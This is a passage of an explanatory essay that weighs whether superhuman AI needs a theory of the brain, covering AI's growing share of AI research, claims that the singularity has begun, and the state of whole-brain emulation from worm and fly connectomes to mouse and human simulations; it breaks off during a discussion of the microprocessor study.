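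Machines can also learn without imitating anyone. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with only the rules of Go and played against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it how people had solved the problems. Its score on a demanding American mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, that model had already been trained on a great deal of human text.

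Go and contest mathematics are convenient because a program can check the result, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a policy is wise or a scientific question is important. Pachocki concedes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. The borrowing may therefore matter for longer in some kinds of work, possibly including choosing what to research.

### A theorem against learning

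In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that no practical method can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they accept that thinking might be a form of computation, but they claim that finding the right program would take an impossible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many error-free examples of human behavior as she likes, each consisting of a situation and a suitable response. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds suitably a little more often than chance. For example, if half of all possible responses would suit a situation, her program must do noticeably better than 50 percent.

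The proof relates this task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be extremely hard in 2022. In his problem, someone receives examples from an unknown source. Either a short program predicts the source perfectly, or no short program predicts it better than chance, and the person must tell which. Anyone with a fast method for the engineer's task of learning human-like behavior could solve this problem quickly by running the method on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a short program must be able to predict the source, and otherwise none can. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for problems this hard.

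The proof depends on requiring the learning method to succeed on any source of examples, including sources that look like well-encrypted messages. Human behavior is one highly structured source, and van Rooij and colleagues did not show that it is among the hard ones. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto made this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). He thinks a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in biases that make a given learning system good at some patterns and bad at others.

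Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about people, because the proof uses no facts about them. The proof's reasoning would apply equally to sorting photographs of cats and dogs, which computers learned to do well years ago. Guerzhoy showed only that the theorem leaves open whether human-like intelligence is learnable.

The theorem's low bar for success is also a problem for its supporters. If ordinary conversation were one of the hard cases, machines should struggle to give suitable replies even slightly more often than chance, but language models do far better. This does not formally refute the theorem, which describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem and so allows success on problems of any fixed size. Van Rooij and colleagues would also call such systems decoys, which resemble human thinking without matching it. But Good's argument would work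 just as well with a decoy that designs better chips.

### Whether AI met the same brake

In 2011, Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to slow AI as well as brain science, and they had good examples. They wrote that an excellent chess program could not use its skill in other games, and that the best medical diagnosis programs could not deduce that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. They suggested this was because AI researchers had been building narrow systems and hoping to combine them, while children acquire general knowledge first and refine it later.

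That diagnosis has held up well, but it counts against their forecast. Training a language model on all kinds of text before giving it special skills follows the order in which they said children learn, and the resulting models have no trouble with tightrope walkers. Engineers adopted this order without finding out how children learn this way.

AI does have something like a brake, because each equal improvement takes far more computation than the one before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation used in training. At that rate, cutting the error by 10 percent takes about eight times as much computation, and halving it takes about a million times as much. But the extra cost is mostly for chips and electricity, which a company can buy, whereas the brake Allen and Greaves had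 in mind was an ever longer list of things to understand. Better methods have also reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

So far, resources and methods have grown faster than the difficulty. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of its four measures of ability. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest task that an AI agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, this rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, or between seven and eight doublings in about two years.

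METR then spent 11 weeks examining the research of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

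Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. The scores also cover tasks that are easy to measure. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, while Epoch AI's estimate for the field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17 percent higher, far less than double. Even so, neither company's figures show the slowdown that Allen and Greaves predicted.

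### AI's share of AI research

The METR estimate matters for Good's argument because the intelligence explosion he predicted requires machines that improve machines. AI researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, and often reserve the term for a system that designs and builds its successor without human help. No company had such a system by December 2026, but several companies had published figures on how much of this work AI was already doing.

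In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often AI agents succeeded without help on tasks that the company's researchers had given them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rates varied widely with the type of work: 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

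These figures are success rates, so the 46 percent is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Anthropic tried to measure that share for its own research more directly, using a scale from Epoch AI that Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI does none of a task. At level 3, it does large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involved. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It worked at level 3 or above on more than 90 percent, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* notes that it was fully autonomous in none.

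An increase in the amount of code written need not bring an equal increase in research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but code is only one part of research. If AI did 90 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole project would go only ten times as fast. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, along with computing power.

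Choosing and inventing ideas seem to be among those tasks. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, those who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

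Shivam describes an Anthropic experiment on an open-ended problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between a weak result and the best attainable one. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent. But people had chosen the problem and written the rules for scoring it, and those tasks are much of what makes research hard.

Machines have therefore begun to help design better machines, as Good described, though people are still involved. Nothing in these reports suggests that this required a theory of the brain.

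### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some leaders of AI companies went further in 2026. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying in January that "we have entered the singularity". Musk repeated the claim in July in a one-line post that did not define "singularity".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on July 25. The reporter of ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the term as the point where AI can improve itself. Altman had written more precisely in a 2025 essay of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code with complete autonomy. If he still meant the larval version, he was describing an early form of Good's loop.

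Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did define his term in an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund, published as Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*. He quoted Vinge and described a future in which AI makes science move so fast that people struggle to keep up. He said there was now convincing evidence that this had begun, and cited AI's results in mathematics, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. In his introduction to the text, he called this the early stages.

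Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded. He said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and, in Shivam's account, described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. He evidently uses "singularity" to mean something still to come.

Several researchers rejected Altman's claim in comments that Shivam collects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he did not think the threshold had been met and believed Altman did not think so either. He pointed out that Altman expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is an objection under Good's definition, which depends on how far machines are designing machines, but it would not affect Clark's claim about the speed of science. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity", which also rules out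 Clark's use of the word unless machines more intelligent than people are producing the progress.

Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems cannot keep learning after training the way people do. He also compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where people may be unable to tell when they have crossed the edge. If he is right, people could pass the point of no return before they agree on how to define the singularity.

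The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from people. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, thought a real singularity would include AI setting its own goals. Requiring AI to set its own goals is a stricter condition than Good, Vinge or Kurzweil set. Good hoped the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to tell people how to control it. A machine that designed its successor because an engineer asked it to would meet his definition.

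The claims were premature by Good's standard in December 2026, since people still chose the research and supplied most of the ideas. Clark's version is more defensible because he claimed only a beginning, and AI was already producing mathematical proofs faster than specialists could read them. Kurzweil's singularity, in which people merge with their machines, had not begun by anyone's account. But none of the objections Shivam reports concerns the brain. Russell and Bostrom said what AI still had to do before they would call it a singularity, and neither included understanding the human mind.

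## The case for copying a brain without understanding it

Training a network is one way to get intelligence that nobody can explain. Copying a brain would be another, because the original already works and a good enough copy should work too. Cannon relied on this idea in his 2011 reply to Allen and Greaves. Sandberg and Bostrom had already worked it out in far more detail in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after an Oxford workshop with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing.

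### Parts and local rules

In Sandberg and Bostrom's account, a computer running an emulation needs a database that describes every relevant part of the brain and its connections. It also needs local rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next, given its own condition and the signals that reach it. The computer applies the rules to every part, updates the database and repeats. If the database and rules are accurate, the computer will reproduce whatever the brain does as a whole, including things the programmers never thought about. For example, some neuroscientists think that rhythmic activity across many neurons binds the features of an object into a single concept. If so, an accurate emulation would produce those rhythms even if its programmers had never heard of the theory.

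According to this argument, researchers can know how a piece of cortex is organized and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is organized that way. Sandberg and Bostrom think researchers could learn everything about the parts and their interactions without any insight into how these produce intelligence.

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions that brain emulation requires. A computer must be able to calculate whatever brain activity affects behavior, which Penrose denies, and engineers must be able to build one powerful enough to do it. The most important assumption is what they call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, individual events no longer matter to what happens at larger scales. For example, someone can emulate an old games console by copying what its processor does to the bits and ignoring the electric currents, because a slight change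 in a current does not alter a bit. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves them out goes wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain is like the fluid, nobody can emulate it.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" ranks eleven possible levels of detail for simulating a brain. At the least detailed level, a model treats the brain as a set of functional modules. It would need little computing power, but its programmers would need a theory of what each module computes. The most detailed level includes the quantum interactions between molecules. Physicists know the rules for these interactions, but no computer could apply them to a whole brain. So the less researchers know about how the brain works, the more detail they have to copy. Most people at the workshop that led to the paper expected the right level to lie between networks of individually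 firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of cells. They thought this would require a scan with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers.

### The theory a scan needs

Allen and Greaves replied that a scan is useless without a theory of how the parts behave. Sandberg and Bostrom had already granted most of this, writing that emulation cannot succeed without "some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to decide which data to collect and some knowledge of the brain's overall behavior to check the result. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much theory is needed.

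The survey that sorted human brain cells into about 3,300 groups suggests that researchers would need a few thousand models of neurons to copy a brain, rather than a separate model for each of its 86 billion neurons. They would also need a way to adjust each model to the individual cell, which may be harder. Different settings of neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, so a model that matches some recordings may still have the wrong settings and fail in a new situation.

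Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by interfering with the brain. In optogenetics, they alter an animal's genes so that light turns chosen neurons on or off, and then observe the effect on other neurons. A fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test, but only about 0.01 percent of them, or about 2 million, are directly connected. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, the map cuts the work of obtaining the missing theory by a factor of about 10,000. Allen and Greaves are right that a map does not contain the theory, but researchers can use it to choose which experiments to do.

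### Recording a living brain

An emulation project has three steps. Researchers record the activity of a living brain, map its structure after death, and use both to build a model that runs on a computer. The recordings supply settings that the map lacks, and they show whether the finished model behaves like the original. Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the recording and mapping of five animals up to September 2025:

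| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About half | All, in several individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80 percent | Whole brain imaged, correction under way |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Whole brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | 1 cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain |
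| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 from one probe | 1 cubic millimeter of cortex |

No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, the threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online version of the survey, raises the threshold to 95 percent, which doesn't change the result.

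The largest recordings of neural activity use calcium imaging. Active neurons take in calcium, so researchers give an animal a gene for a protein that glows brighter as calcium rises. A microscope can then film many thousands of cells at once. The best zebrafish recording covers some 70,000 neurons for two hours, at one picture a second. Calcium imaging usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, while an electrical pulse in a neuron lasts about a millisecond. Electrodes can detect each pulse, but only in the hundreds or few thousand cells near them.

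Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of information such recordings capture per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Recording has worked well in zebrafish partly because their larvae are transparent. A mouse's brain scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimeters. In humans, calcium imaging would require genetically modifying the brain, and surgeons can insert only a few probes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

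If they are right, a human emulation will need more theory than the 2008 argument suggests. Researchers would have to infer each neuron's behavior from its shape, connections and molecules. They would first have to develop a method for this in small animals, where they can check its results against the neurons' recorded behavior, and then hope it works in people. Nobody has such a method yet, even for the worm.

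### Mapping the wiring

Mapping does not have this physical limit, because a preserved brain can be mapped slowly. Researchers spent about fifteen years making the first map of a whole nervous system, the roundworm's, tracing neurons through printed micrographs with colored pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Software now does most of the tracing, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Most of the savings are in human labor. In a 2018 trial, researchers reconstructed 120 fly neurons at 11.2 hours of work per neuron. Within a few years, people were spending about 19 minutes per neuron correcting the software's mistakes.

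Mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion. Another fall by the same factor as the one from $16,500 to $100 per neuron would bring this down to about $52 billion, but the first fall took roughly forty years.

Even $8.6 trillion may be too low, because human neurons are larger and more branched than those of a baby fish. In 2024, Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about 1 cubic millimeter of cortex removed from a patient with epilepsy. The images filled 1.4 million gigabytes. Software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, but by publication experts had fully corrected only 104 of the neurons, each of which took more than three and a half hours. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 150 million people working full time for a year.

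Zanichelli and colleagues describe this sample as 0.00007 percent of the brain in one place and 0.000001 percent in another. A human brain has a volume of 1 to 1.4 million cubic millimeters, so one cubic millimeter is 0.00007 to 0.0001 percent of it, or about a millionth. The second figure is probably a millionth written as a decimal, with a percent sign added by mistake.

### The price of a mouse

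The next large goal is a complete map of a mouse brain, and estimates of its cost differ enormously. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds medical research, published a study of what making one would take. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, summarizes the figures. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, costing $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the traces by hand would then cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

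Schons thinks three inventions have made it possible to map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million:

- Expansion microscopy uses a swelling gel to enlarge brain tissue up to twentyfold, so that an ordinary light microscope, which is faster than an electron microscope, can show the connections.
- The nonprofit E11 Bio developed protein barcodes, combinations of proteins that make each neuron light up in its own color, so that software can recognize two distant fragments as the same cell.
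- PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, traces neurons with few errors and can check about 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue an hour.

Wellcome's total is $100 to $300 per neuron, and Schons's is $1.43. Most of the difference is the cost of correction, which depends on how well the new tools work on a whole brain. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimeter, and a mouse brain is about 44,000 times larger. At the speed Schons gives for PATHFINDER, one copy would take about 750 years to check a whole mouse brain, so finishing in five years would require 150 copies running in parallel. A large company could easily afford that, but PATHFINDER's accuracy has not yet been shown at that scale. The 2025 survey, which Schons helped to write, is less optimistic and estimates that a full mouse program would need an investment of between $100 million and about $1 billion.

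A map of a human brain would cost about $120 billion at Schons's price per neuron, or closer to $270 billion if the cost depends on the volume of tissue. Both figures are far below $8.6 trillion, but either would make the map one of the most expensive scientific projects ever undertaken.

### A fly brain on a computer

The fruit fly offers the best test so far of how much a model can do with little more than a wiring map. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of about 127,400 neurons, built from the map of an adult female's brain.

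The map supplied real measurements of which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Software had also predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits its targets. For the rest, Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same simple rule, with numbers from earlier studies of flies:

1. The neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back there after a disturbance.
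2. When another neuron fires, each synapse from it pushes the voltage up or down after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds.
3. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

The fly brain model has only one adjusted number, the strength of a synapse, which was set to 0.275 millivolts so that the model's response to sugar resembled the known response of a fly. The input from one synapse fades within a few milliseconds, but the neuron takes about 20 to respond fully, so the input raises its voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to act together to make it fire.

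The model leaves out a great deal. Its neurons fire only when something excites them, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously. It omits the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical connections between them, and neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that can act on distant cells. It also has no internal states such as hunger.

Still, the model could simulate how a taste leads to a movement. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. It fired in only 1 run out of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, so the result evidently depends on the real wiring.

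Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions in live flies, using light to activate one cell type at a time. They covered 106 types that they could also find in the map. The model predicted that 11 of these would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 had one. Overall, 95 percent of the predictions were correct, but most cell types do nothing to the proboscis, so predicting no effect for every type would have been right 87 percent of the time. It is more informative that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that work, with one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91 percent agreed with the experiments. Without these 106 cell types, the figure was 84 percent.

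Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons made feeding less likely, though they could not stop it when the sugar was strong. Experiments on live flies showed the same. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to a neuron involved in cleaning the antennae, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, and recordings confirmed this, although the map alone might suggest that both would. The grooming result is especially useful because Shiu and colleagues had set the model's one adjustable number using the feeding circuit.

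Two of the model's failures show what it lacks. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by quieting a neuron that holds the movement back. In the model that neuron is already silent, so quieting it has no effect. Another type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea cells alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. Usnea therefore seems to work through neuropeptide signals, which the model omits.

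These results support Sandberg and Bostrom, since nobody programmed the purpose of any circuit into the model. They also show that a crude theory of the neuron can be enough, which Allen and Greaves would probably not have expected. But the successes are all in short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's exact firing rates to be right, and small errors may matter much more in behavior that lasts for minutes or depends on memory.

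### A body for the fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, showed a video of a simulated fly that follows taste cues toward slices of banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was the one published in 2024, and that Eon had not yet released the new part, which connects the model to a body.

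*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) describes the work as an integration of existing models. The body came from NeuroMechFly, a published physical model with 87 joints based on X-ray scans of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons. The brain model calculates a response, and the program turns the activity of certain output neurons into commands that move the body, which changes what it senses next.

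A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain toward the body, and Eon used only a few of them. Two steer, one sets the walking speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding. Eon set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, which earlier researchers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company compares this to a driver who uses a steering wheel and pedals without controlling each event in the engine. The lifelike walk in the video is therefore evidence that the controllers are good, but only weak evidence about the brain model. The fly also has a simulated visual system, but Eon calls its signals somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

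The simulated fly does not learn, because its connections never change with experience. It also has no hormones, hunger or mating state to change how it responds to the same taste. By Schons's criteria, an emulation must include hormones, some cells other than neurons, and wiring that changes with activity, and he wrote that no existing model meets these requirements. Eon Systems warns that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behavior. The demonstration's main contribution is a closed loop in which researchers can test better brain models as they become available.

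A more complete map may help connect the model to the body. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and other collaborators, and called it the largest brain map to date. It covers about 166,000 neurons, including about 33,000 in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map behind Shiu's model does not include the cord. With the cord in the model, researchers could follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons of the legs and rely less on hand-chosen commands. They would still have to find out how strongly each motor neuron makes its muscle contract, which the map does not show.

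### Models of mouse and human brains

Models of larger brains can have a realistic number of neurons, but no complete map exists of how those neurons connect. In 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model has about 2,600 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 4,000 in the one cubic millimeter of mouse cortex that has been mapped. Nobody has mapped the rest, so the researchers generated the wiring from statistics about which kinds of cells tend to connect. The simulation showed that a computer can run a model of that size, but it could not test whether a copy of one mouse's cortex would behave like that mouse.

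The largest model of a human brain has the same weakness on a greater scale. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons and about 48 trillion synapses on some 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the wiring from scans that divided the brain into cubes 3 millimeters wide, each holding about 2 million neurons on average. They adjusted the model until its activity resembled the brain scans of a person looking at pictures, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The model also predicted the person's emotional ratings of the pictures fairly well. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Because the researchers fitted the model to averages over millions of cells, a good match does not show that any single neuron behaves correctly.

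Computers are no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ calculations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Kurzweil estimated the same speed in 2005 for a simulation of every synapse. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the model Nvidia introduced in 2022, has about 8 petabytes of memory. Sending signals between so many chips quickly enough is still difficult, but engineers have made much more progress on that than neuroscientists have on collecting the data for the model.

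A digital twin is another approach, and it doesn't need a map. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network learned to predict how individual neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data. In November 2026, The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, reported on a Stanford University project to develop a human digital twin. If the human twin learns from recordings of activity, as the mouse network did, it will be a simulation rather than an emulation. It will also have far less data to learn from, because no one can record tens of thousands of single neurons in a person. A good twin could be very useful in medicine, but it would not test Sandberg and Bostrom's argument.

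### Forecasts of a human emulation

Schons used to find the idea of emulating a brain absurd. After a year of research, he expects emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae within years and thinks the first human one will likely come within the next few decades. His forecast depends on enormous investment, and the field is still tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

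Neuroscientists generally expect it to take longer. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for a 2025 study, and the median forecasts were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Companies are much more optimistic. The Decoder reports that Eon planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Even Schons's fast schedule allows five years for the mouse's wiring alone, so Eon would have to beat that schedule or use a model with largely guessed connections, like the one on Fugaku.

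Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. A model that shows waking and sleeping patterns typical of a human brain would satisfy one of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria. A stricter one requires an emulation to behave more like one particular person than like anyone else and to keep most of that person's memories and skills. The Fudan model is closer to meeting the first than the second, and some forecasters may expect decades between the two. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard tests. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because its goal was well defined, while nobody could measure how far AI was from success. AI researchers now have many such measures, though they disagree about which matter.

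### Whether an emulation could come before superhuman AI

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case that emulation would come first. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he reported asking experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had moved toward human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, which implies that the whole distance takes two to four centuries. Hanson thought emulation would probably take about one century, because it needs only better scanners, better models of cells and faster computers.

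His reasoning was sensible in 2016, but it depended on AI continuing at its old pace. Within ten years, AI agents were completing programming tasks that take an expert a day, and no one had emulated a fly in a way that met Schons's criteria. Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped it would make advanced AI safer, but he has become less sure of this because AI is developing so fast.

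In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave another reason to doubt that emulation would come first. While working towards a full copy, researchers would learn a good deal about how parts of the brain work, and engineers could use this to build a brain-inspired AI before the copy was finished. That AI would need only the useful principles, as in Kurzweil's plan.

AI is also doing much of the work toward emulation. Better tracing software is the main reason mapping has become so much cheaper, and a superhuman AI could presumably improve the microscopes and cell models too. Advanced AI therefore seems more likely to help produce the first human emulation than an emulation is to produce the first superhuman AI. Emulation could come first if governments stopped AI development or current AI methods reached a limit, provided that work on brain mapping continued.

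If an emulation did come first, it might still take time to set off Good's intelligence explosion. A faithful copy of an engineer is only as intelligent as the engineer, but a computer can run many copies, perhaps at high speed. At 100 times normal speed, an emulated engineer would do a century of thinking in a year. At the speed of the Fudan model, a single day of thinking would take two to four months, so reaching 100 times normal speed would require computers about 10,000 times faster.

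The copies could also study themselves. Researchers could stop an emulation, silence any neuron, run it again from the same state and compare the results, which they cannot do with a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to make an emulation an ideal subject for neuroscience. If so, people might understand the mind only after copying it.

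## Does a complete record of a system explain it?

Researchers already have the kind of access to computer chips and artificial neural networks that an emulation would give them to a brain. They have also had a nearly complete wiring diagram of one animal's nervous system for 40 years. None of these records was an explanation by itself, but people have used each one to learn general principles, predict what the system will do, or explain its mechanism part by part.

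### The worm

In 1986, John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Its 302 neurons form about 5,000 chemical synapses with each other and about 2,000 with muscles, as well as about 600 electrical junctions.

The map works best for reflexes. A year before it came out, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to explain how a worm escapes a touch. Neurons that detect a touch near the head connect to intermediate neurons that make the worm crawl backward, and neurons that detect a touch near the tail connect to others that make it crawl forward. When Chalfie's team killed selected neurons with a laser, the worms lost the responses that the wiring suggested they would lose. Biologists can explain how this reflex works and make predictions from that explanation.

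Nobody can do the same for the worm's behavior as a whole. The 1986 images showed where the synapses are, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit, so modelers must fill in those details. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models with a simulated body can now reproduce specific behaviors.

The map also leaves out signals that do not travel along the wiring. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the signals often differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. One reason was neuropeptides, the signaling molecules that the fly brain model leaves out. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second between neurons with no direct connection, and many disappeared in mutant worms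 that could not release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues could predict the worm's spontaneous brain activity better from the effects they measured than from the wiring.

Chemical signals can also change what the same wiring does. A worm on a patch of food either stays in one place to eat or roams in search of more, and each state can last for minutes. A wiring diagram of the worm would look the same in both states, but in 2013 Steven Flavell and colleagues found that serotonin prolongs staying and a neuropeptide called PDF prolongs roaming.

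The wiring of the worm C. elegans was mapped 40 years ago, and there is still no complete theory of the animal. People who doubt that brain maps will explain brains often cite this. It is good evidence that wiring alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that a complete record would also fall short, because researchers have never had one for the worm. They are still working out which neurons respond to which neuropeptides, and they have recorded only about half of its neurons at once.

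It is also unclear what success would look like. In a 2014 paper, *OpenWorm*, an open project to build a digital worm, considered a version of Turing's imitation game in which judges try to tell the model's behavior from a real worm's. The paper explains that physicists can compare Mercury's predicted orbit with the observed one, but that many biological phenomena are not defined exactly enough for such a comparison. If a model passed the test, its builders would have reproduced a worm's behavior but might still be unable to explain it.

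### The microprocessor

A computer chip is a better test because its record can be complete. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 chip as if it were an animal's brain. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's early game console used a very similar one. An earlier team had photographed the silicon and worked out how the chip's 3,510 main transistors connect, then used these connections to write a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behavior.

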